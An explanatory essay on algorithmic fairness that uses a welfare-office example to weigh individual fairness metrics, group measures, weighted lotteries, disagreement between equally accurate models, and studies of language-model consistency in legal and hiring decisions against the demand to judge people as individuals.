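Someone who can choose the metric can make any system pass. Räz considers a data set that distinguishes every person from every other, perhaps because it includes fingerprints, and a metric that puts any two people at a distance of 1. Two people's chances can never differ by more than 1, so every system passes. Nobody would openly propose that metric, but a metric gets closer to it as it gives more weight to details that few people share.

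### Would a group measure do better?

Comparing the groups' average scores would have revealed both changes to the lottery. Eva argues more generally that a group measure called base rate tracking can replace the Lipschitz condition. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members who actually have the trait being predicted. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 40% of city applicants and 30% of rural applicants are in serious hardship, the average scores should be 0.10 apart. In the lottery, if the original scores were accurate, 60% of each group was in serious hardship. The averages should therefore have stayed equal, but the fold left them 0.18 apart.

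Eva's main argument for this measure is that base rates show how similar two groups are, whereas nothing comparable exists for two individuals. He asks what would make two people similar with respect to whether they will like the next James Bond film. A second algorithm could find the features that best predict the answer, but then someone would have to check whether that algorithm was fair. Equally accurate algorithms might also use different features and so produce different similarity metrics, with no principled way to decide between them.

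Eva concedes that base rate tracking can miss unfairness within a group. If Ana and Cora both live in the city and the office swaps their scores, the city's average doesn't change. But he argues that the Lipschitz condition can detect the swap only with a metric that nobody knows how to construct. He adds that if the office swapped many people's scores, other group measures, such as error rates, would reveal the problem.

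That reply is weaker for consistency than for discrimination. One swap among 400 city applicants would hardly affect any statistic about the group, but Cora would have lost a grant to someone with fewer overdue bills and the same rent. An auditor doesn't need a complete similarity metric to see that this is wrong. Base rate tracking also fails to detect High Risk, because raising everyone's score equally doesn't change the difference between the averages. It also fails to detect the office that gave every rural applicant 0.30. If 30% of city applicants are in hardship too, and their scores are calibrated, both averages are 0.30. A test for equal error rates would expose that office, since it wrongly refuses every rural applicant in hardship, but the test wouldn't identify the rural applicant whose form matches Cora's.

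Using base rates also requires judgement. Somebody must choose which groups to compare, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that people disagree about how to define categories such as race and gender. The office also has to know how many people in each group were in hardship, including those it refused. Base rate tracking is a useful second test, especially against manipulation like the fold, but it does not answer Ana's question.

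### Differences that the features leave out

A system may be accurate, and nobody may have tampered with it, but it can still fail to treat like cases alike if its features leave out a difference that matters. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, develop this argument with an American mortgage lender whose system predicts very reliably who will repay. Four applicants are equally likely to default:

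- A is a single mother who couldn't get reliable, affordable childcare and has gaps in her employment as a result.
- B and C are a couple in a historically redlined district, meaning one where lenders long refused loans because of the residents' race. It has underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby.
- D is just as risky a borrower but hasn't suffered a comparable injustice.

The lender refuses all four, and it appears to have treated like cases alike because their credit risk is the same. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that it has treated unlike cases alike, because structural injustice helped to cause the risk that A, B and C present. They define structural injustice as social rules and practices that systematically disadvantage some groups. The system bases its predictions on the effects of that injustice but contains no information about the cause, and its predictions will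 remain accurate as long as the injustice continues.

Removing race from the data wouldn't solve this, because other features carry much of the same information. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can reflect past discrimination, since redlined areas tend to have more heat-radiating pavement and fewer trees. Including race isn't enough either because, as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach stress, disadvantages don't simply add up. Women might be less likely than men to have paid work, and Black people less likely than white people, yet Black women were employed at higher rates than white women or Black men. That was because they were under more economic pressure to take jobs and more domestic work was open to them. A metric that added one distance for sex and another for race would misjudge how Black women compare with everyone else.

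The lender can reasonably answer that only the probability of repayment matters to a loan, and that lending A money she can't repay might leave her worse off. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach suggest that the lender consider other options too, such as a different rate or different conditions, and don't insist that it approve her application as it stands. The lender might also say that what happened to A was unjust, but that the lender itself wasn't inconsistent. Whether that is right depends on how broadly one understands "alike in the relevant respects", and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach openly defend a broader understanding than most philosophers do.

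Part of their argument also holds on the narrower understanding, because a form can omit something that the decision-maker itself considers relevant. The welfare office would agree that losing one's income matters to hardship. But any metric calculated from its form puts Ana and Ben at distance 0, so the Lipschitz condition requires the office to give them exactly the same chance. If Ben's loss makes him needier than Ana, the office must treat unlike cases alike to get a perfect score, whereas in the earlier examples the measure only failed to detect a wrong.

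### What the score is evidence of

A perfect score on the Lipschitz condition shows that the system was consistent relative to a stated metric. For every pair of records the auditor checked, the difference in treatment was no greater than the distance the metric gave. With a sensible metric, a perfect score rules out a caseworker who moves the cut-off for friends, or an office that reads the forms of city applicants but picks rural applicants at random.

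Fleisher calls a pass "defeasible evidence" that a decision was fair, meaning that other facts, such as an unexpected failure on a group measure, can outweigh it. The strength of the evidence depends on the metric. If an audit reports 97% consistency but doesn't state which features were used to calculate the distance, who chose them and why, Ana cannot tell whether the office compared her with the right people.

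A failure is also only evidence, because a sharp cut-off breaks the Lipschitz condition wherever the office puts it. But it identifies a particular pair of people, so Ana can ask why she and Cora were treated differently. The office can try to name a relevant difference between them that the metric left out. If it can defend that difference and apply it to other applicants, the metric needs correcting. If it can't, and has no independent reason for drawing a sharp line between them, it should reconsider at least one of the two decisions.

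## Would the same person get the same decision twice?

An auditor who compares Ana with Cora learns how the office treated two people in one batch of decisions. Ana could also ask whether the office would refuse her again if it reprocessed her form. It always would under its fixed formula and cut-off of 0.50, but it might not under the lottery that met the Lipschitz condition.

### Equal chances and unequal results

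Ana and Ben submitted identical forms, and the lottery gives each of them a 0.42 chance of a grant. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but the probability that exactly one of them gets the money is 2 × 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.49. Two separate draws for Ana would give different answers with the same probability.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend lotteries for goods too scarce to go to everyone who deserves them. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that she get it. Suppose two patients who are alike in every relevant way need the only available kidney. Both have a claim to it, and simply giving it to one would override the other's claim. A lottery offers each of them a "surrogate satisfaction", which is a real chance of getting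 the kidney. Broome added that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should get some chance too.

Jain and colleagues turn this into a weighted lottery. The office draws one winner at a time, and each person's chance is their claim divided by the total of the claims still in the draw. If one grant were left for Ana, Ben and Cora, and their scores measured their claims, the total would be 1.35. Cora's chance would be 0.51 ÷ 1.35, or 0.38, and Ana and Ben would have 0.31 each, whereas a rule that always chose the highest scorer would give Cora the grant every time.

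They also point out that scores are uncertain and that a fixed rule repeats its mistakes. If five charities used the same model and cut-off and one wrongly refused a person, the other four would refuse her too. If each charity instead held its own lottery and gave her a 0.42 chance of acceptance, the probability that all five would refuse her would be 0.58⁵, or about 0.07.

In a well-known counterexample, a Virginia judge, James Shull, settled a difficult child-custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's Supreme Court permanently removed him from office. The parents had equal chances, but they were entitled to a judgement about what was best for the child. A lottery is also hard to defend when nothing is scarce. If the fund can pay everyone in serious hardship and Ana is one of them, it should pay her rather than give her a 0.42 chance of the money.

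Another objection is that nobody can say exactly how strong a person's claim is. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating a scarce good has this problem, and a cut-off does have it too. The office would also have to stop people from entering the lottery again. Someone who entered three times would have a chance of 1 − 0.58³, or about 0.80, of succeeding at least once, so the lottery would reward persistence more than need.

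Giving people equal chances can satisfy consistency when their claims are equal and there isn't enough for everyone. Otherwise, the office needs another reason to leave the result to luck.

### Random corrections for group fairness

Some developers use randomness to equalise error rates between groups. When the office raises a group's cut-off, it wrongly approves fewer people in that group but wrongly refuses more. With one cut-off per group, there may be no useful setting that makes both error rates match across groups. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed giving each group two cut-offs. The office refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves people in between at random, with a fixed probability for each group. A version for systems that output only yes or no reverses some of the answers, and *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual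 and Group Fairness* (2018) notes that these are chosen at random.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the two-cut-off method to American credit scores from 2003. It gave white applicants these chances of a loan:

| Credit score | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 49.5 | 50% |

An applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance of a loan, although the risk of default is only 1.03 times as high as at 25. Between 25 and 49.5, the risk falls to less than a sixth of its level at 25, but the chance of a loan stays the same. Black applicants in their own middle range had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get, and no black applicant could get a 50% chance. Small and colleagues regard this as a separate kind of unfairness.

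The proposed remedy is to replace the sudden steps with a curve, so that the chance rises gradually with the score. An applicant who scores 49.5 then has 2.6 to 5.25 times the chance of one who scores 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy barely changed. For white applicants, it was 82.42% with the steps and 82.43% to 82.44% with the curves. Error rates remained almost equal between groups.

The curves stop tiny differences in score from causing large differences in people's chances, but two applicants with the same score can still get opposite decisions. Broome's argument justifies choosing between them by lot only if the bank is short of money to lend. The bank would have to tell the rejected applicant that it drew lots to balance its error rates, which is harder to accept than losing a draw for the only available kidney.

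### Equally accurate models that disagree

A decision can depend on luck even when the office never draws lots, because chance may have affected which model it uses. Suppose another training run produced a model that gives less weight to overdue bills and more to rent than the office's existing one. The new model starts everyone at 0.05, then adds 0.06 for each overdue bill and 0.12 for each 10% of income spent on rent. Hugo, a new applicant, has five overdue bills and spends 10% of his income on rent.

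| Applicant | Existing model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.42, refusal | 0.53, approval |
| Ben | 0.42, refusal | 0.53, approval |
| Cora | 0.51, approval | 0.59, approval |
| Hugo | 0.57, approval | 0.47, refusal |

On past records, both models might be right about 80 people in every 100. They agree about everybody if they are wrong about the same 20, and disagree about 40 if their mistakes don't overlap at all. The office can't use accuracy alone to tell which of these is true, or to justify preferring the model that refuses Ana.

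Equally valid models can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, distinguishes this from whether a prediction is correct. For some patients, the prediction depended on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point for training.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced a measure of this called self-consistency. It is the probability that two models agree about a person when the same procedure has trained them on different samples of the data. If *B* models produce *B*₀ refusals and *B*₁ approvals for one person, then

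self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ ÷ (*B*(*B* − 1))

If 80 of 101 models refused Ana and 21 approved her, her self-consistency would be 0.67. A 51–50 split would lower it to about 0.5, the level expected from coin tosses.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended. They measured self-consistency, the probability that two of these models make the same prediction for the same person. It was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test set and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a group fairness audit could have looked reassuring even though many individual predictions were close to arbitrary.

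Cooper and colleagues' solution is to let the models vote and make no prediction when the models disagree too much. In a test on predicting incomes from census data, the error rate was close to 40% for the people the system did not classify and 8% for the rest. This is a sensible use of disagreement, but someone has to decide the unclassified cases another way. With the threshold Cooper and colleagues used, those cases would include almost half of the people in the COMPAS test.

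More recent work suggests the problem can be much smaller. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built possible replacements for RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and two models chosen at random gave the same result for a given person 91% of the time. Most of the conflicting results were for people close to the cut-off.

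This doesn't overturn the COMPAS result, because the two studies used different data and different kinds of model. Singh and Castillo used simple points systems and required that a worse record never lower a person's risk score, which may have made the models' predictions more alike.

They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, because the person facing punishment should get the benefit of the doubt. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as future reoffenders from an average of 43.0% for their ordinary points models to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The welfare office could similarly pay anyone whom at least one good model approves, which would help Ana, Ben and Hugo but cost more.

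Disagreement between models also matters less if the score doesn't determine the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average. The officers also read the essays and recommendations, and the university used no cut-off, so the result is little reassurance for someone like Ana, whose score decides the outcome.

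Fairness metrics can be unstable too. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports a finding by Ganesh and colleagues that group fairness results varied substantially from one training run to another. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports a finding by Long and colleagues that trying to improve group fairness results may make individual predictions more arbitrary.

### When is an arbitrary decision a wrong?

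Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue that an arbitrary decision by a single lender or employer does not generally wrong the person it affects. They think the most plausible complaint of arbitrariness is that a decision-maker has chosen a method that serves its own aims badly. A lender that does this loses money, but it has no duty to borrowers to pursue profit efficiently. They accept that racial discrimination is wrong, but they do not think its arbitrariness makes it wrong, since discrimination can be profitable. An employer may also wrong people by ignoring criteria it has announced, because applicants may have relied on them.

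They don't think "treat like cases alike" supports the complaint. They argue that if a rule separates people who are alike with respect to its purpose, it is a poor rule for that purpose, which is the same complaint they have already rejected.

Their view changes when many organisations use the same model, or train different models on the same data. One quirk can then exclude a person from most jobs or loans. Such a serious harm needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even an accurate rule may not justify so much exclusion. They recommend keeping several equally good models and choosing one at random for each decision, so that nobody is refused everywhere for the same reason.

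The first part of this argument is less convincing for a welfare office. The office exists to help people in hardship, so a poor method fails Ana as well as the office. She also has no other office to try, so a single quirk in its model is enough to exclude her. The remedy is a problem too, because if the office picked a model at random for each applicant, it could pay Ana and refuse Ben even if their forms were identical. Using different models is easier to defend across organisations, where it gives people a second chance, than within one office.

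### Asking a language model again

Organisations can now put a case to a language model, a system that reads and writes ordinary text, instead of training a model on forms. Language models can give different answers to identical requests. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. Some variation may still remain, perhaps because the servers running the model perform the calculations in slightly different ways.

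Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote up 500 questions from American appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero and counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

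Those models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current ones. The questions were also deliberately hard. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only that they weighed the arguments differently. These may be cases like Marmor's robbers, in which more than one decision is reasonable. But a litigant who loses on one run and would have won on the next still has reason to object, because nothing about the case explains the difference.

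Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hiring. They put 191 borderline applications, with invented résumés, through each of two screening procedures three times. In one, the model scored each application in a single request, with a pass mark of 0.75. In the other, one copy of the model asked questions on the employer's behalf, and another copy answered them from the résumé. The table shows how many of the 191 applications passed on some runs and failed on others.

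| Model | One request, original cut-off | One request, lower cut-off | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 14 | 21 |

The single request looks extremely reliable at the original cut-off, mainly because almost everyone fails. Across all three runs, GPT-5.5 passed only 26 of 573 applications, and rejecting everyone would produce perfectly repeatable decisions. When Gao and Jiang lowered the cut-off so that about as many applications passed as with two agents, between 7% and 8% had mixed results.

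An application that passes three times can still fail a later run. Gao and Jiang took the applications that had passed all three runs and ran them three more times. With two agents, 45 of 56 passed all three again, and with a single request (at the lower cut-off) 60 of 71 did. The choice of procedure mattered more. GPT-5.5 consistently passed 43 applications with the single request and 36 with two agents, but only 24 were in both groups.

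Many of the changes happen near a cut-off, as they did with the Catalan models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a specialised decision model called Jev five times on a grading task and found that about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. The answers with changed verdicts all had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. Ana at 0.42 and Cora at 0.51 would both fall in that range.

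Changing the form of a request can affect a model's answer more than repeating the request does. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked the model Qwen-3.5-9B 30 questions about contracts, three times in each of four request set-ups. Each question got the same answer every time within a set-up, but switching set-ups changed as many as 24 of 90 answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which studied models as evaluators, found that a model can become more consistent across repeated requests but less consistent across reworded ones. An office that tested only exact repeats could therefore miss the larger source of inconsistency.

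Comparable figures for lending are harder to find. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested language models on loan approval with several wordings of the same instruction, which is a suitable way to measure whether the same applicant would get the same decision twice. Human judges aren't a consistent benchmark either, since most of those in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) decided similar cases the same way only 60–80% of the time.

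### Which repeats test consistency?

Running an identical case twice is the most direct of these tests because it doesn't require a similarity metric. If the office's system refuses Ana's form in the morning and pays it in the afternoon, and no rule or shortage of money explains the change, the office has been inconsistent by any standard.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changes how a résumé presents a candidate, then checks whether the candidate still ranks above or below the same rival. A rewording test like this measures consistency only if both versions describe the same competence, and deciding whether they do takes some judgement. For a job that involves writing, better wording might be a relevant difference.

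If an equally accurate model would have paid Ana, that shows the office had only a weak reason for refusing her. It doesn't show that the office treated her differently from anyone else, provided the office applies one fixed model to everybody. The office would be inconsistent if it switched models in March and then paid somebody whose circumstances and form were the same as Ana's were in February.

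*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a test closer to legal precedent. The test gives a language model the same application twice alongside past cases, first with all of those cases marked as approved and then with all of them marked as denied. A model that follows the marks is consistent with earlier decisions, but it will also copy earlier mistakes, as the office would if it paid Eli because it had wrongly paid Dev.

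Agreement can also hide a real dispute. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had models and human examiners grade the same answers from the Thai bar exam. Three leading models reached an agreement score of 0.77, against 0.36 for the three examiners. But the models agreed because they converged on the reading that most of the examiners favoured, so a candidate whose answer deserved credit on the other reading would have been denied it every time.

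An office can get perfect repeatability by using a fixed rule. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which concerns advice to students, points out that such a rule always gives the same output for the same input. The welfare office's existing model is already repeatable in this way. It will give Ben 0.42 every time, because the form doesn't record that he lost his income. The alternative model would give him 0.53 and the grant, but it would do the same for someone with an identical form who was still earning a full wage.

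## Can any metric show that a person was judged as an individual?

Ben complained that nobody at the welfare office looked at his case. Binns argues that individual fairness has no answer to a complaint like this, even though the name suggests that it should. In steps, the argument is:

1. A model represents each person as a set of features.
2. Everyone with the same features gets the same output.
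3. That output depends on what happened to earlier people who had those features.
4. So the model judges each person as a member of a group, which consists of everyone with the same features.
5. Individual fairness limits how differently a system may treat people with similar features, but it changes nothing in steps 1 to 4. It amounts to group fairness with very small groups.
6. Individual justice forbids judging people by generalisations about a group, so even individually fair models are individually unjust.

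Steps 1 and 2 describe the office's model accurately, but step 3 understates how much Ana's score depends on other people. Even if very few people share her features, her score depends partly on every past applicant, because the office fitted its weights to all of them, including people with five overdue bills, who are nothing like her.

Step 6 is weaker because it assumes the no-generalising reading, which no human judge could satisfy. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier paper by Binns, reports both this objection and the view that algorithmic systems fail to treat people as individuals "by design".

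Steps 1 and 2 are enough for a simpler argument, which needs only the assumption that Ben's lost income should have counted.

### Records that cannot tell Ben from Ana

A fairness metric computes a number from a table of records. In the office's table, Ana's row and Ben's row are identical, so swapping their names would not change any metric's result.

Ben's row and every metric would be the same if he had kept his job. The office would then have missed nothing, but in fact it has missed the most important thing about him. No calculation on the table could show which is true, whether it uses an individual measure, a group measure or one not yet invented. A column for sex might distinguish Ana's row from Ben's, but it wouldn't show that he had lost his income.

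The table also leaves out how the office reached its decisions. Suppose two offices have applicants who all happen to have nothing to add to their forms. One office phones every applicant to ask whether it should know anything else, and the other phones nobody. Both offices make the same decisions and score the same on every metric, although only the first would have found out about someone like Ben.

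In computer science, a decision problem is a yes-or-no question about inputs from a fixed range. Binns also argues that individual justice may require information, or a way of reasoning, that nobody included in that range.

### Evidence that needs two people

Ben-David and colleagues exclude complaints like Ben's by definition. They require every fairness notion to compare people, so a lone case always counts as fair. For individual fairness notions, they also require that whenever a system is unfair, there is an "evidence set", a limited number of people whose treatment proves the unfairness no matter who else is in the data.

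Two people are enough to show that a decision rule violates the Lipschitz condition. Under the cut-off, Ana and Cora are 0.10 apart and get opposite decisions, and adding other applicants wouldn't change that. Statistical parity has no evidence sets, because adding or removing applicants can always make the approval rates equal or unequal.

An evidence set must contain at least two people. Ben-David and colleagues also want the measure to identify who in the set was mistreated. This can't be everyone, because on their view a person is worse off only if somebody else is better off. Ben and Cora also form an evidence set, but it proves Ana's complaint, which Ben shares, and not Ben's own. If Cora had never applied, that evidence would not exist, but Ben would still have his own complaint.

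They also propose unfairness scores for individual people, which they say put the "individual" back into individual fairness. One of these is the probability that an applicant drawn at random would complete an evidence set in which, say, Ana is the mistreated person. If 12 in every 100 applicants would do so, her score is 0.12. The score measures how easily she could find somebody to compare herself with, which could help in an appeal, but Ben has the same score.

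### More features and smaller groups

If the office added a field for caring duties, Ana's and Ben's rows would differ. Cen and Raghavan (2022) call this individualisation in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, and would describe Ben's case as "partial observability". A model that can't distinguish two kinds of people treats them alike, which usually suits only one kind. In their example, a computer science department that admits graduate students on their undergraduate subject and grades alone may reject qualified people who gained their experience at work.

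Extra features divide the past cases more finely. Suppose the office has 10,000 past applicants, six possible answers about bills and ten about rent. That makes 60 combinations, with an average of about 167 people in each. Ten more yes-or-no questions would raise the number of combinations to 61,440, and most of them would contain nobody. Cen and Raghavan describe the same problem in medicine. A program that bases its predictions on similar earlier patients will find fewer similar patients if it also considers each patient's height and weight in every year of their life.

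So somebody has to decide which similarities to use and which to ignore. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named this the problem of the reference class. As *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him, an event "may be incorporated in many reference classes", each of which can give it a different probability. The office's archive might contain these groups:

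| Past applicants like Ben in this respect | Number | In serious hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Two overdue bills, 30% of income spent on rent | 200 | 42% |
| Caring for a dying parent | 50 | 70% |
| In the same job for the previous ten years | 400 | 20% |
| All of these | 2 | 50% |

Nothing in the archive shows that any one of these percentages is Ben's own probability. The last group describes him best, but it has only two people, too few to support any estimate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a life insurer that wants to know the probability that Alice will die within a year. The insurer could group her with people of her age, sex and blood pressure, or also consider her weight, job and vaccinations, but if it used everything it knows about her, it would run out of similar people.

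### Can anyone observe Ben's true probability?

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) calls this kind of reasoning "group to individual" and contrasts it with "individual to group". Machine learning normally works the second way, with a model that gives each person a number. But Alice will live through next year only once, so nobody can check her number by observing how often the outcome happens to her. An auditor has to average the numbers over a large group and compare the average with what happened to that group.

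Roth and colleagues show that how often an outcome occurs in a group doesn't determine each member's probability of it. In one world, the probability of rain might be one half every day. In another, God might have chosen at random, before time began, which days would certainly be wet and which would certainly be dry. A record of the weather would look the same in both. Likewise, if 42 of 100 people with Ben's form are in serious hardship, each may have had a probability of 0.42, or 42 may have had a probability of 1 and the rest 0.

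For the hardship fund, the second description is clearly better. Ben either is in serious hardship or isn't, and the 0.42 reflects the office's uncertainty about which. Cen and Raghavan call this uncertainty "epistemic" because more knowledge would reduce it. A court predicting whether somebody will reoffend also faces "aleatoric" uncertainty, which no available information could remove. The office has less excuse than the court for relying on a probability, because it could ask Ben.

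*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem. It separates the question of which class to choose from a deeper worry that arises only for theories on which every event has one true probability. If probabilities are just predictions that models make, there is no true number that the office could get wrong. But then Ben's 0.42 isn't a fact about Ben, and an accurate set of such numbers can't show that the office judged him correctly.

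The problem also affects group measures. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues against the common claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person comes from, because everyone belongs to many groups. For example, 42% of both the city and the rural applicants who score 0.42 might be in serious hardship, while the figure for carers with that score is 80%. Ben is both a city applicant and a carer, so it is unclear what his score means.

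Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group. Among everyone who scored 0.42 and really was in serious hardship, for example, the proportion in hardship is 100%, not 42%. This group is arguably contrived, since the office can't pick out its members in advance, but that objection doesn't apply to an ordinary group such as carers. Hu concludes that it is a fallacy to infer what one member's score means from the rate in a chosen group, and finds the same mistake in arguments for other group measures.

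Roth and colleagues reply that people can still contest individual forecasts. When two models disagree substantially about many people, those people include a large group for which the models predict different averages. Suppose the office's model gives 1,000 past applicants an average score of 0.42 and a rival gives them 0.53. If 530 of them were in hardship, the office's model is wrong about the group, and adding 0.11 to its scores for those people will improve it. Repeating this produces two models that agree about almost everyone.

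The models will still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest referring these people to experts or giving them the more favourable prediction, which the office can do because there are so few. That would help people like Ana, whose result depends on which model the office happens to use. It wouldn't help Ben, because two models that use the same two fields can agree on his score without either taking account of his job. Roth and colleagues point out that although their method guarantees agreement, the models can still be wrong.

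### Counting mistakes

Error rates seem more promising because they compare the office's decision with the truth about each applicant. If Ben was in serious hardship, refusing him was a mistake, and the rate of wrongful refusals should include it.

But to record him correctly, an investigator must first learn about his parent and his job and decide that they amount to serious hardship. That is the individual judgement he asked for, and the metric only counts its result.

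A correct decision needn't come from a proper judgement either. If a clerk typed 3 instead of 2 for Ben's overdue bills, his score would be 0.51 and he would get the grant. The error rate would improve, but still nobody would have looked at his case. Conversely, Cen and Raghavan point out that a defendant in jail can't prove she would have come to court if the judge had granted bail, so nobody can show that refusing it was a mistake. We can still ask whether the judge took enough care to justify detaining her.

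Error rates are still useful if the office is willing to investigate. It could visit 200 randomly chosen applicants it had refused. If 30 of them were in serious hardship for reasons missing from the form, it would know that about 15% of its refusals were failures of the kind Ben complains about. But it wouldn't know which of the other refused applicants were in the same position.

*Average Individual Fairness* (2019) gives each person an error rate, averaged over many different decisions about them, and requires everyone's rate to be equal. This measure might suit a company that makes hundreds of small predictions about every customer. But Ben has applied for one grant, so his error rate can only be 0% or 100%. Even if the office made 50 decisions about him, an average would give the hardship grant the same weight as a parking permit.

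### Comparing the system with an auditor

Telukunta and Nadendla's non-comparative metric, which compares the system with a human auditor, requires that

*d*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) < ε for every *x*

Here *g*(*x*) is the system's output for a person with features *x*, *f*(*x*) is the auditor's, *d* is the distance between the two, and ε is the limit on that distance.

They prove that a system close to a consistent auditor must be fairly consistent itself. If the system's scores are always within 0.03 of the auditor's, and the auditor gives two similar people scores 0.05 apart, the system's scores for them can differ by at most 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.11. But they also describe a bank and an auditor that agree perfectly, yet both approve one applicant and refuse another of equal merit, although neither merits a loan.

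*On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2020), the first version of this work, states its aim as treating each person "as he/she deserves or merits". In one example, a man's credit limit on an Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, despite their similar profiles. The imagined auditor would allow $3,000 to anyone with a good enough credit score who pays on time, and $1,000 to others. This is a general rule with two inputs. It doesn't compare the husband with the wife, but it takes no more account of the particulars of either than the office's model does of Ben's.

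The definition could be more useful if the auditor knew more than the system. Suppose the auditor interviews Ana and Ben before giving each a score:

| Applicant | Office's score | Auditor's score after interview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

This metric does distinguish Ben from Ana. For a model that uses only the form, the best compromise is to give them both 0.66, which leaves a gap of 0.24 for each. The office could interview a sample of applicants to measure how much its form leaves out.

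But calculating Ben's gap requires an auditor to judge his case individually first. A small gap would also show less than a large one, because an auditor who never thought to ask about work might also have given Ben 0.42.

### Letting a language model read the file

Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that most, if not all, data-driven rules had fixed inputs, whereas a judge could respond to a new fact on hearing it. A language model isn't limited to fixed inputs. If Ben attaches a letter about caring for his parent, the model can read it even though the form has no field for that.

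The best evidence on how such models treat a full file comes from repeating experiments first run on judges. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, on a dispute about a car accident. The model had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap, to an injury worth $750,000. The file included the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the legal sources they cited. Eight versions varied the applicable law, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, for example because that person was caring for a sick aunt.

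GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so only 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a war-crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant had shown remorse, although this had influenced 31 human judges. GPT-4o didn't decide like those judges even when prompted to.

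These results are impressive for consistency but show less about individual justice, because the sick aunt was legally irrelevant and the right response was to ignore her. Ben needs a decision-maker that can recognize when caring for a relative does matter and act on it, even against the usual rule. If the office instructs a model to pay anyone who scores at least 0.50, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will refuse Ben even after reading his letter. It might pay him if it were instructed to help anyone in serious hardship.

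Posner and Saran raise a similar doubt about their own results. Legal realists hold that judges depart from the formal law for moral and practical reasons, and these departures may help the law develop and keep public support. An AI judge that never departed from the formal law could therefore endanger the rule of law.

The language model generalises, as caseworkers do. A more practical limit is that it can consider only what is in the file, and Ben might not mention his parent unless somebody asks.

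The design of these experiments suggests a better metric than similarity. The office could run 100 refused applications as they stand, then with an added sentence saying that the applicant has just lost their income, and then with an irrelevant sentence instead, such as one about a favourite football team. If the first addition turned 70 refusals into approvals and the second turned 2, that would be good evidence that the system responds to lost income and ignores football. But this only tests facts that the tester thinks of, and people most need individual attention when nobody has anticipated their circumstances.

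### What could an auditor measure under each reading?

If individual justice forbids all generalising, there is nothing to measure, because any model fitted to past cases generalises and so fails. Binns's phrase "only superficially" would then be too mild, and elsewhere in the paper he does say that individual justice contradicts individual fairness. But this reading is no reason for the office to prefer a caseworker, who would fail too.

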